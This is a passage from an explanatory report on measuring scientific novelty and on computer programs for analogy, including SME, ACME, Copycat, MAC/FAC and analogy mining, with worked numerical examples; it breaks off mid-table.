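For each topic, the model multiplies the weights of all the keywords, then adds up the results and multiplies by the keywords' popularities. Suppose there are two topics and three equally popular keywords, with weights A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.2) and C = (0.1, 0.9). A with B gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and A with C gives 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The model therefore predicts A with B about four times as often as A with C, so a paper that joins A with C is more surprising. After training on earlier years, the model could tell a real combination from a random one more than 95% of the time.

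Shi and Evans scored how surprising a paper's combination of keywords was and, separately, how surprising its combination of cited journals was. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% by citations for its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keyword combinations were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising journal combinations were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were extreme on both measures were hits, about five times the rate for a random paper.

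This seems to contradict Uzzi and colleagues, who found the most hits among papers that were conventional overall. Part of the difference may come from the multiplication in the model. If a paper on A and B adds a third keyword with the same weights as A, λ is about 0.65, compared with 0.09 if it adds C instead. A single odd keyword can therefore make an otherwise ordinary paper very surprising, so both measures may pick out much the same papers.

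Shi and Evans also found that "expeditions", in which scientists publish in a journal far from their usual ones, predicted hits better than authors with varied careers or teams drawn from different fields did. Biomedical papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely to be hits. Among patents, surprising combinations only doubled the chance of a hit, and expeditions made no significant difference. Shi and Evans suggest this is because inventors, unlike scientists, do not have to get past reviewers who guard the boundaries of a field.

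Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, studied how later papers use a piece of work and found a much weaker connection with distance. They classified each citation by what else the citing paper cites. A citation is *foundational* if the citing paper cites more of the work's successors than its predecessors, *extensional* if it cites more predecessors than successors, and *generalising* if it cites neither. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, cites an older kind of network along with many of its successors, so that citation is foundational. It cites layer normalisation, a technique it uses as a component, without any predecessors or successors, so that citation is generalising.

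Papers that became foundations had references only 0.01 standard deviations further apart than average, and generalising papers had references 0.05 further apart, while the references of extensional papers were 0.35 standard deviations closer together. The foundation index was the best of the study's measures at identifying Nobel-winning papers, so this evidence suggests that drawing on distant sources does little to distinguish the papers that open up a field. Distance matters more after publication, because papers in the more generalising half were 114% more likely than the rest to be cited in other domains.

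### Do the scores measure novelty, and do citations measure value?

A paper can cite a journal without using an idea from it. A biologist, for example, may cite a statistics journal only for a routine test. Euler's infinite polynomial would probably count as conventional because it connected two neighbouring parts of mathematics. One of Shi and Evans's examples, a paper describing a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases, scored in the 97th percentile for surprising contexts but only the 15th for surprising contents. It became one of the 15 most cited papers ever because so many biologists used the program.

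Prize-winning papers and highly cited papers also tend to combine ideas differently. Nobel-winning papers in Shi and Evans's data had unusually surprising contents but less surprising contexts than the average paper. Citations vary with the habits of each field and with social and institutional influences, as *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes, and scientists can be wrong about a paper they cite often.

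Researchers have begun to check novelty scores against expert opinion. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) compares the z-score and a new text-based score with tags that experts had given to papers. The new score agreed with all the novelty-related tags, while the z-score did less well. The z-score remains in common use, partly because databases now supply it ready-made. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), for instance, takes it from the public dataset SciSciNet.

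The largest test so far is a competition that the University of Sussex, RAND Europe and others launched in September 2025. According to Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, more than 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers, and 30 teams tried to predict the ratings. The winning system uses a language model to read each paper in full and check its references.

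Agreement with experts may not be enough to validate a novelty measure, because experts find it hard to rate novelty separately from quality. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) used 200 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, half rated very high for technical novelty and half very low. They tested a system in which a language model compares a paper with earlier work, and its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings. When they gave it summaries of the earlier work related to a different paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the system was hardly using the comparison. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation almost vanished, because the system was mostly recognising papers that reviewers would accept. Liu and Zhai tested ten novelty systems, though not the z-score, and none worked consistently well.

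### Distant sources and rejected ideas

Citation databases leave out unpublished papers, and this alone can make unusual combinations look better than they are. Suppose scientists write up 1,000 familiar combinations and 1,000 unusual ones, and 50 of each are excellent. Reviewers recognise all the excellent papers but are harder on unusual work, so they accept 500 of the familiar papers and only 200 of the unusual ones. Among published papers, 10% of the familiar combinations and 25% of the unusual ones are then excellent, although the share was 5% for both before review. Shi and Evans expect the success of surprising papers to depend on the scepticism they must survive in peer review.

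Some design competitions keep their rejected entries, which offers a way around the problem. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do The Best Design Ideas (Really) Come From Conceptually Distant Sources of Inspiration?*, studied OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social problems such as discarded electronics. Participants first post "inspirations", such as accounts of how someone solved a similar problem, and then propose concepts and cite the inspirations they used. A panel of experts shortlists the most promising concepts. Of 2,341 concepts in 12 challenges, 707 cited at least one inspiration, and the panel shortlisted 110 of those, or about 16%.

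Chan and colleagues measured distance with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. An inspiration's distance was the difference between its mixture and that of the challenge description. On a sample of inspirations, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the average judgment of five people, slightly better than the best agreement between any two of the five.

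Concepts with more distant sources were less likely to be shortlisted. Each extra standard deviation in the average distance of a concept's sources lowered the log-odds of shortlisting by 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.71), which would take a concept from a 16% chance to about 11%. The interval was wide but excluded any benefit from distance. The distance of a concept's single most distant source had a similar effect (0.33). The results hardly varied between challenges, and concepts that relied on distant sources did about as well as those that cited no inspirations.

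Some earlier experiments found that distant sources led to better ideas, while others found no difference or the opposite. Most of the experiments had 12 or fewer people in each group, and the four with at least 18 were evenly split. When Chan and Schunn recorded a professional engineering team at work, they found no strong connection between distant analogies and creative leaps.

The OpenIDEO result also has limits. Participants may have forgotten some of their sources, and their projects were social rather than scientific. The panel looked for ideas that were both new and useful, so distant sources could have made ideas newer without making them better overall. Chan and Schunn (2015) mention the same possibility for combinations of distant concepts. Like the citation studies, this one is correlational, so people who chose distant sources may have differed from those who chose near ones.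 This is a reason to assign the sources experimentally, as researchers at Princeton have done with both people and language models.

Expertise might explain why Shi and Evans's expeditions succeed despite these results. Someone using a distant source has to understand it, ignore its irrelevant details and adapt the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who already know the distant field can skip much of this work and discard shallow parallels early, though the researchers knew of hardly any direct tests. A physicist who applies a familiar method to a problem in biology would then appear in the citation data to be combining distant ideas, even though the method was not distant for the physicist.

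## How can a program map one domain onto another?

A physicist who applies a familiar method to biology has to work out which parts of the biological problem correspond to which parts of the physical one. In the 1980s researchers began writing programs to do this mapping. The best-known ones start from a source and a target that a person has chosen, then map one onto the other and draw inferences. Other programs search for a source.

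### Structure-mapping theory

Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory starts from the observation that more similarities do not make an analogy better. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the doubling matters.

To separate the similarities that matter from the rest, Gentner writes knowledge as statements about objects. An *attribute* describes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A *relation* connects two or more things, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A relation that connects statements is a *higher-order* relation, as in CAUSE(ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)). On Gentner's account, people interpreting an analogy drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. If they cannot keep every relation, they follow the *systematicity principle* and choose the ones that higher-order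 relations tie together into a system.

Gentner's main example is the textbook comparison of the atom to the solar system (which, as it happens, Rutherford's 1911 paper does not make). People who hear it conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter, although the Sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. The equations of motion show why:

F = GMm/R² = ma = MA

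Here M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, A and a are their accelerations, R is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet circles the Sun. If the planet were the heavier body, the Sun would circle it. The equations link mass, distance, force and motion in one system that does not include temperature. Equations of the same form hold for an electron and a nucleus, with electric charges replacing the masses in the force law.

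Gentner's systematicity principle depends only on the form of the statements. She rejected a rule that would favour causal knowledge directly, because some good analogies are not causal. Suppose a teacher explains how a warm house loses heat in winter by comparing heat to water in a vessel. A student who knows that the vessel has a lid, and that puncturing it when full makes the water flow out, will probably carry over the puncture rather than the lid. On Gentner's account, this is because the puncture statement has more relations nested inside it. This preference seems to develop with age. In work that Gentner and colleagues cite, eight-year-olds did better at difficult mappings when the source was systematic, but five-year-olds did not.

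### Water and heat in the Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, usually called SME. One of their examples is the pair of vessels and the cup of coffee from the start of this report. They gave the program these statements:

| Water (source) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
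| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE(the GREATER-pressure statement, the FLOW statement) | |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

The target has no CAUSE statement. PRESSURE, TEMPERATURE and DIAMETER are *functions*, which stand for a quantity belonging to an object.

**Local matches.** SME pairs each source statement with every target statement that has the same predicate, so FLOW pairs with FLOW. It then pairs the items in the same position inside two matched statements. PRESSURE can pair with TEMPERATURE only because each is inside a GREATER. Functions and objects can pair this way even if their names differ, but relations must have identical names. The example produces 14 pairs, some of which conflict. Water pairs with heat because of FLOW, and with coffee because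 both are liquids.

**Consistency.** SME then enforces the two rules that people follow when they map. Each item can have only one partner (the *one-to-one* rule), and if two statements are paired, their corresponding parts must be paired too (*parallel connectivity*). So if SME pairs the FLOW statements, it must also pair beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat and pipe with bar. For each pair, SME records which other pairs conflict with it.

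**Merging.** SME groups each topmost matched statement with everything beneath it. This gives bundles for pressure, diameter and flow, and two small ones for LIQUID and FLAT-TOP. SME first joins compatible bundles that belong to the same larger statement in the source, such as pressure and flow, which are both part of the CAUSE statement. It then joins any other compatible bundles. The diameter bundle cannot join the pressure bundle, because both use the same GREATER statement in the target.

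**Scoring.** Each pair receives evidence between 0 and 1. Two relations with the same name get 0.5, and statements with the same depth of nesting get 0.3. A pair gets 0.4 if its parts look able to match. Each pair also passes 80% of its own evidence down to the pairs beneath it. Two pieces of evidence a and b combine as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so:

- GREATER with GREATER: 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. (It does not get the 0.4, because its parts are functions with different names.)
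- FLOW with FLOW: 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.79.
- PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee): 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 from above, combined with 0.4, gives 0.712.
- water with heat: 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632.
- beaker with coffee: 0.932, because it receives evidence from the flow, pressure and diameter matches together.

Passing evidence downwards is how the program implements systematicity, since an object deep inside a large matched structure collects evidence from everything above it. The score of a whole mapping is the sum over its pairs. In *The Structure-Mapping Engine* the three finished mappings score as follows:

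| Mapping | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure as temperature, water as heat | 0.65 + 2 × 0.712 + 0.79 + 2 × 0.932 + 2 × 0.632 | 5.99 |
| Diameter as temperature | 0.65 + 2 × 0.712 + 2 × 0.932 | 3.94 |
| Water as coffee | 2 × 0.79 + 0.865 | 2.44 |

**Candidate inference.** In the best mapping, both parts of the source's CAUSE statement have partners in the target, but the CAUSE statement itself does not. SME copies it across with the partners substituted:

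CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar))

In words, the difference in temperature makes the heat flow. If the target had contained no FLOW statement, SME would have copied that too, and would have invented placeholder objects to correspond to the water and the pipe. Eighteenth-century physicists did something similar when they supposed that a fluid of heat ran through the metal. SME does little to check such inferences. It rejects an inference that reverses a fact already in the target, such as "the planet is more massive than the Sun" when the target contains the opposite. Other programs do any further testing, such as Falkenhainer's PHINEAS, which used SME to find and refine models of physical processes.

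The result in this example depends largely on one line of the input, the CAUSE statement. A mapping that joined the *diameter* match to the flow match would also score 5.99, because it would contain the same kinds of pairs. SME does not build it, because the flow bundle has already joined the pressure bundle under CAUSE. If the person describing the vessels had left out that statement, the two mappings would have tied, and the program would have had nothing to infer.

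SME is fast when descriptions have a lot of structure. On a 1980s computer, it took a few seconds on most examples. Its worst case is a long list of unconnected facts that all use the same predicate. With ten such facts on each side, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and no structure that favors one pairing over another. A later version, described in *Incremental Structure-Mapping* (1994), can extend a mapping when new facts arrive. According to Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across a surprisingly broad range of human thinking.

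### ACME

Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard took a different approach in 1989 with ACME, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine. SME forbids a mapping that breaks the one-to-one rule, while ACME only makes it less likely. It creates one unit for each possible correspondence, such as "water–heat" or "water–coffee", and gives each unit an activation, a number showing how strongly the network currently favours it. Links between the units represent three kinds of constraint:

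- *Structural.* Correspondences that fit together raise each other's activation, and rivals lower it.
- *Semantic.* Correspondences between predicates with similar meanings get extra support, so the names need not be identical.
- *Pragmatic.* Correspondences that matter to the thinker's goal get extra support.

The network then updates all the units repeatedly until they stop changing. A common rule for this is

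new a = 0.9a + s(1 − a) − c(1 + a)

where a is a unit's activation, s the support it receives and c the conflict. Support pushes a towards 1 and conflict pushes it towards −1.

A simplified version of the water and heat problem needs only five units. Suppose "flow–flow" and "liquid–liquid" each get constant support of 0.1 because the paired names are the same. "Flow–flow" supports "water–heat" and "beaker–coffee", which also support each other. "Liquid–liquid" supports "water–coffee", which conflicts with both "water–heat" and "beaker–coffee". Each supporting link adds 0.1 times the activation of the unit at its other end, and each conflicting link subtracts 0.2 times that activation. Units with negative activation send nothing, and every unit starts at 0. After three updates, "water–heat" and "water–coffee" are nearly equal, at 0.026 and 0.023. But "water–coffee" conflicts with two units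 that support each other, so the network settles with "water–heat" and "beaker–coffee" at about 0.55 and "water–coffee" at about −0.46.

Holyoak and Gentner disagreed about whether goals affect mapping itself. Gentner accepted that goals affect which source a person thinks of and whether the resulting inference is useful, but not the mapping. In ACME, goals act during mapping. *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1996) reports three experiments in which people mapped between situations whose structure left some correspondences open. Changing people's goals changed the mappings they preferred. This supports Holyoak's view when the structural matches are equally good, but it does not show that a goal can override a clearly better match.

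### Copycat

SME and ACME both receive finished descriptions. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wanted a program that would work out its own description of a situation while looking for the analogy. To make this manageable, they restricted the program, Copycat, to puzzles about strings of letters. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) begins with this one: if abc changes to abd, how should ijk change in the same way?

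When asked to change ijk in the same way that abc was changed to abd, almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet". One could also answer ijd, by seeing it as "replace the rightmost letter by d", or leave ijk alone because it has no c to replace. All three answers follow some rule, so Copycat has to find a sensible level of description.

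Copycat knows each letter only by its neighbours in the alphabet, and its alphabet does not wrap round from z to a. It has three main parts:

- The *Slipnet* is a network of concepts such as "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation that rises when the program finds an instance of it. Links between concepts set how easily one may replace another, which Mitchell calls *slippage*. When "opposite" is active, for example, "rightmost" can more easily slip to "leftmost".
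- *Codelets* are small pieces of code that run one after another in a partly random order. One might propose that b is the successor of a, another that jjj forms a group, and another that the c in abc corresponds to the k in ijk. Others test these proposals, and build them or break them up.
- *Temperature* runs from 100, when the program has found no structure, down towards 0. The higher it is, the more randomly the codelets choose.

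With ijk, both strings are runs of successive letters, c corresponds to k because both are rightmost, and the rule applies unchanged.

The string xyz is harder, because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, which Copycat cannot produce. Some prefer xyd or xyy. Mitchell considers wyz the best answer. It depends on noticing that abc starts with the first letter of the alphabet and xyz ends with the last. If a corresponds to z, then "first letter of the alphabet" slips to "last", "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which turns xyz into wyz.

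Because its choices are partly random, Copycat gives different answers on different runs. Mitchell ran it 1,000 times on a puzzle in which mrrjjj takes the place of ijk. It answered mrrkkk 705 times, treating jjj as a unit and moving it one letter on. It answered mrrjjjj 42 times, after detecting that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and increasing the last to 4. The average final temperature was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj. A lower temperature means a more coherent structure, so Copycat rated its rarer answer as the better one. In one run that Mitchell traces step by step, the temperature fell from 100 to 36, at which point the program would still have answered mrrkkk. It then detected the group lengths and finished with mrrjjjj at a temperature of 11.

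Copycat's designers never tried it on the analogy between water and heat. Burns and Holyoak (1994) point out that it is hard to say whether ACME or Copycat is the better model, because the two were designed for different problems. Hofstadter's group later applied similar methods to objects on a café table and to the design of typefaces. Copycat's successor, Metacat, still works on short strings of letters but also monitors its own actions (*Metacat Home Page*).

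### Theory projection in mathematics

Mathematics is a natural place for a wider test because mathematicians already write their knowledge as formal statements. Helmar Gust, Kai-Uwe Kühnberger and Ute Schmid developed *heuristic-driven theory projection*, in which source and target are each a list of axioms in formal logic. The program searches for the most specific pattern that covers an axiom from each list, putting a variable wherever the two differ. From x + 0 = x and x · 1 = x it gets x ∘ e = x, which pairs addition with multiplication and 0 with 1. Matched relations and operations can have different names, whereas SME requires matched relations to share a name. The program then carries unmatched source axioms across to the target. Addition also has the axiom that every x has a partner x′ with x + x′ = 0, so the program infers, as a candidate, that every x has a partner with x · x′ =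 1. This is false for whole numbers, since no whole number times 2 gives 1. Extending the numbers to include fractions makes it true for every number except 0, so even a failed inference can suggest a useful extension of the target. Markus Guhe, Alison Pease and colleagues used the method to reconstruct known mathematics, modelling how people might build arithmetic from everyday experiences such as collecting objects and moving along a path.

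### The dispute over hand-coded inputs

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that programs like SME leave the hard part to a person, who has to decide that pressure, temperature and flow are worth mentioning and write them in matching form. By then, they argued, the person has already seen the analogy, and the program only has to line up the pieces. They also thought that no single description could serve every purpose. DNA resembles a zipper in how its two strands separate, and the source code of a program in how it carries information. They argued that a description with the facts needed for every such comparison would be too large to use, so a program has to build the description and find the mapping together, as Copycat does.

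The inputs that Falkenhainer and colleagues published give this objection some support. In one story, a hunter attacks a bird called Karla and fails because the hunter's weapon lacks feathers. Karla offers some feathers, and the hunter promises not to attack again. In a matching story, the country of Gagrach attacks Zerdia with missiles and fails because it lacks a supercomputer, which Zerdia then offers. Each description contains five CAUSE statements in the same order. In the code's labels, the hunter "takes" the feathers and Gagrach "buys" the supercomputer, but the coders wrote both relations as OBTAIN. SME matches relations only if their names are identical, so TAKE and BUY would not have matched.

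The heat example is just as sensitive. Suppose someone who had never heard the analogy described the coffee, and wrote HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube) instead of using GREATER, and CONDUCTS(bar, heat) instead of using FLOW. Only LIQUID and FLAT-TOP would still match. The 14 local matches would drop to three, and the program's only mapping would be the one that pairs water with coffee.

Kenneth Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in 1998 that mapping can be a separate process even if people go back and forth between describing and mapping, because a program can map, revise its description and map again. SME had also worked on descriptions that other programs had generated for other purposes. Copycat also relies on hand-coding, since its designers chose the concepts in the Slipnet, including "opposite" and "group length", with letter puzzles in mind. SME could move to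 a new subject with a new description, while Copycat would need new concepts and codelets.

Each side was largely right about the other's program. How much credit a program deserves depends on whether the person who wrote the descriptions knew which analogy it was meant to find. Falkenhainer and colleagues saw part of this problem in 1989. They warned that adjusting the rules for each new example would produce a series of "wind-up toys", and they used the same few sets of rules throughout. But they had not systematically tested how much the results depended on the weights. They also described a drawing program by Janice Skorstad that would produce both a picture for human participants and the matching SME input, leaving a researcher less room to slant the input. Later structure-mapping work loosened the rule about identical names, so that if Fido races after Fluffy and Mary keeps texting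 Fred, both relations can count as pursuing.

### King, man, woman and queen

Embeddings seemed to offer a way round hand-coding, because a neural network learns them from ordinary text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that they could solve some four-term analogies by adding and subtracting word embeddings. "Man is to king as woman is to what?" becomes

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Suppose each word has only two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and most of those numbers have no such simple meaning. Let king be (8, 3), man (2, 3) and woman (2, 1). Then king − man + woman = (8, 1). If queen is also (8, 1), the arithmetic gives the right answer.

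Real words do not line up so neatly. Queen also differs from king in other ways, partly because writers use the words in different contexts. Suppose queen is at (7, −1). The cosine between (8, 1) and queen is then 55/57.0 = 0.965, but the cosine between (8, 1) and *king* is 67/68.9 = 0.973, so the nearest word to the answer is king itself. This happens often with real embeddings, because the difference between man and woman is small compared with the distance between king and most other words. The standard test hides the problem by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers. With king excluded, queen comes first.

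In 2016 Tal Linzen showed that for some kinds of question a program could ignore man and woman, choose the nearest neighbour of king, and still do well. The full method did well on capitals of countries and on many grammatical forms, such as plurals. But when Anna Gladkova, Aleksandr Drozd and Satoshi Matsuoka tested it on 40 relations the same year, it did badly on many others, including synonyms and the relation of part to whole.

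A subtraction also captures only one relation between two words. It cannot express that a difference in pressure *causes* a flow, so it has nothing like systematicity and cannot produce a candidate inference about causes. It can complete a four-word pattern, but the analogy between water and heat requires matching several connected relations at once.

### Who writes the predicates now

The parties to the older dispute now agree on much of what a mapping is. In a 2025 overview, Gentner reports general agreement that people align similar relations and match objects by their roles, and good evidence that they prefer connected systems of relations. Gentner founded structure-mapping theory and so is not neutral, but both ACME and SME include the one-to-one rule and the preference for connected relations. Researchers still disagree about whether causal analogies need a separate process, as Holyoak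 and others have argued.

The hand-written input has changed more. In 2008 Peter Turney built a program that needs only two lists of words, such as the parts of the solar system and the parts of an atom. It searches a large collection of text for phrases that link the words within each list, then pairs words across the two lists so that their links are as alike as possible. On twenty problems it did about as well as people. Someone still had to choose the words, and including "pressure" but not "diameter" already supplies part of the answer.

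Language models can supply the relations as well. In 2023 Shahar Jacob, Chen Shani and Dafna Shahaf published FAME, which also starts from the names of things. It collects relations between them from several sources, including a language model, and uses embeddings to judge which relations are similar enough to match. It then looks for the best one-to-one mapping. It solved 81.2% of problems with two objects on each side, compared with 50% for guessing, and 77.8% of larger ones, compared with 13.1% for guessing. FAME can also match parts of two domains and suggest missing objects, much as SME creates placeholders.

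A language model can also write the whole description. Given a passage about a cup of coffee, it can list the objects, relations and causes, which are then passed to a matching program. Newer systems of this kind keep the older models' explicit lists of relations, check for one-to-one and parallel matches, and candidate inferences that someone can test. Because the check is mechanical, it can catch a fluent explanation that matches the coffee to the beaker in one sentence and to the water in the next. Embeddings or a language model can also match relations whose names differ, such as HOTTER-THAN and GREATER, which the original SME could not do.

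Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's objection still applies to such a system, because a language model has probably been trained on many textbooks that compare heat to water. When asked to describe the coffee, it may write FLOW because of that comparison, just as the researchers did in 1989. A fairer test would have one model describe the source and another the target, without giving either the other's subject, and would use two subjects that nobody had compared in print before the models were trained.

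## How can a program find a useful analogue in a distant field?

SME can match water to heat once someone has given it descriptions of both. A scientist with a new problem has only the target, and has to find a source among everything that anyone knows. People are bad at this, and their failures have shaped the programs that researchers built to do it.

### Why people miss distant analogues

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether students miss the link between the fortress story and the tumour problem because they have forgotten the story. In the fourth experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, and wrote each out from memory before trying to solve the tumour problem. The 12 who then got a hint had recalled 32 of the fortress story's 43 statements on average, and the 15 who got no hint had recalled 34. Yet 11 of the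 12 thought of the converging rays, compared with 3 of the 15. Two of those 3 gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories.

The fifth experiment dropped the irrelevant stories, and 41% of the students who read the fortress story first then solved the tumour problem without a hint. Another group worked on the problem for ten minutes before reading the story, and 35% solved it straight after reading. Working on the problem first did not seem to make students more likely to use the story.

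The hint makes the task much easier than real research, because it tells the students that an analogue exists and leaves them at most three stories to check. Gick and Holyoak point out that the students may have tried each story in turn, which nobody can do with a lifetime of memories.

A source can also lead people to one good answer and away from others. In the second experiment, 28% of students who read no story proposed protecting the healthy tissue in some way, such as making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read the fortress story and been told to use it.

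*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) tested which kinds of similarity remind people of an earlier story. Students read 32 short stories, and about a week later read 20 new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. One of the old stories, also used by SME's designers, was about Karla the hawk. Its new counterpart could be about an eagle and a sportsman or about the countries of Zerdia and Gagrach, and could keep the plot or change what caused what. Other people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other.

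| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and the same plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 53% | 2.70 |
| Different characters, same plot (an analogy) | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither, only similar single events | 9% | 2.58 |

Soundness depended on the plot and recall on the characters, and the correlation between the two measures across all the pairs was 0.008. In an earlier run with slightly different stories, recall of analogies was higher, at 44%, but recall of stories with similar characters and a different plot was 78%. A third experiment used pairs that had almost nothing in common except their characters, such as a story about three countries at war and one about three countries competing for tourists. Students recalled 17% of these, compared with 7% of the analogies.

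People sometimes come up with a distant source themselves. One of Gick and Holyoak's students said the idea of converging rays came from an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs, in which lasers from several angles fuse the filament without harming the glass. In *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, Blanchette and Dunbar (1998) suspected that laboratory studies miss this ability because the experimenter chooses the sources people must retrieve. They asked participants to spend 20 minutes inventing analogies for a campaign about eliminating a government's budget deficit. Of the 262 analogies, 191 (73%) had the same underlying structure as the deficit but came from outside money, politics and economics.

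Blanchette and Dunbar's result shows that people can produce many relational analogies when asked, but it is weaker evidence of how well they search. Most of what people know has nothing to do with budgets, so most of their sources could come from other fields even if surface similarity made each budget-like source far easier to recall. The count also leaves out useful sources that nobody thought of. A scientist usually needs one particular source that solves the problem, while the participants could use any that made a point.

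One remedy is to store the abstract pattern that examples share instead of the details of each one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people read two stories and describe what the stories had in common before attempting the tumour problem. Those who described the shared pattern better were more likely to apply it to the problem. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) likewise report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that abstracting from analogies helps people recall past events that share the same relations. The search programs below also compare abstract descriptions of problems instead of their wording.

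### A cheap filter, then a careful match

A computer can check every item in its memory, but checking each one carefully is slow. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994), short for "many are called but few are chosen", divides the work into two stages.

The MAC stage ignores structure. It reduces each description to a *content vector*, which lists how often each predicate occurs, scaled to length 1. It then scores each item in memory by the cosine between its vector and the target's, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. MAC keeps the best item and any other whose score is within 10% of it. The FAC stage runs SME on the items MAC kept, and again keeps the best match and any within 10% of it.

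The coffee and the ice cube show how this can go wrong. Suppose that memory holds the two vessels, as Falkenhainer and colleagues described them, and a glass of iced tea in a warm room. Leaving out the count of objects, the vectors before scaling are:

| Predicate | Coffee and ice (target) | Two vessels | Iced tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| TEMPERATURE | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FLOW | 1 | 1 | 0 |
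| LIQUID | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLAT-TOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PRESSURE | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DIAMETER | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CAUSE | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the vessels, the products add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. The two vectors have lengths √8 and √16, so the score is 5/(2.83 × 4) = 0.44. For the tea, the sum is 7 and the score is 7/(2.83 × 2.65) = 0.94. Any score below about 0.84 fails the 10% rule, so MAC discards the vessels and SME never receives the one source that could explain the flow of heat. The vessels might have passed if memory had held nothing about tea.

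The filter saves a great deal of time. On the workstation that Forbus and colleagues used, comparing two content vectors took about 0.002 seconds and an SME match took about 4 seconds. At those speeds, filtering a million memories would take about half an hour, and matching them all in full would take about 46 days.

Forbus and colleagues wanted a model of human memory, and the program did well by that standard. They stored four variants of each of nine stories, including Karla's, and used the originals as targets. MAC passed on 3.4 stories per target and FAC kept 1.6. On average the program retrieved 0.78 stories with similar characters and the same plot, 0.44 with similar characters only, 0.22 analogies, and none that shared only single events. People show the same order. When the vectors counted only attributes, such as LIQUID, no setting of the two cut-offs reproduced the human pattern.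 Vectors that counted only relations reproduced it only when MAC let through about half of the memory, which is too much for a useful filter.

A program that misses analogies as often as people do is not much use for discovery. With looser cut-offs in the MAC stage, the program retrieved more analogies than people do, and eventually irrelevant stories as well. Forbus and colleagues counted those settings as failures, but someone searching for distant sources might prefer some of them. A more serious obstacle is that every item in memory must be described in matching predicates, and the simulations used 45 stories that the researchers had encoded themselves.

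### Same purpose, different mechanism

Hope and Kittur (2017), in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, working with Joel Chan and Dafna Shahaf, gave up on full relational descriptions. They argued that two pieces of information are enough to find useful analogies: what a thing is for (its *purpose*) and how it works (its *mechanism*). A search can then ask for items with a similar purpose and a different mechanism. Formally, given a product with purpose vector p and mechanism vector m, the program looks for the product i that

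minimises d(p, pᵢ), subject to d(m, mᵢ) ≥ t

where d is the distance between two vectors and t is a threshold that rules out products that work in nearly the same way.

Suppose someone wants a new design for a phone case that also charges the phone. In this made-up example, each purpose vector has two entries, for supplying power and protecting from damage, and each mechanism vector has three, for batteries, body movement and padding. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of the same kind is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

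| Product | Purpose | Mechanism | Purpose similarity | Mechanism similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging case (the query) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0, 0) | | |
| Another battery case | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Suit that generates power as the wearer moves | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Padded sleeve | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0 |

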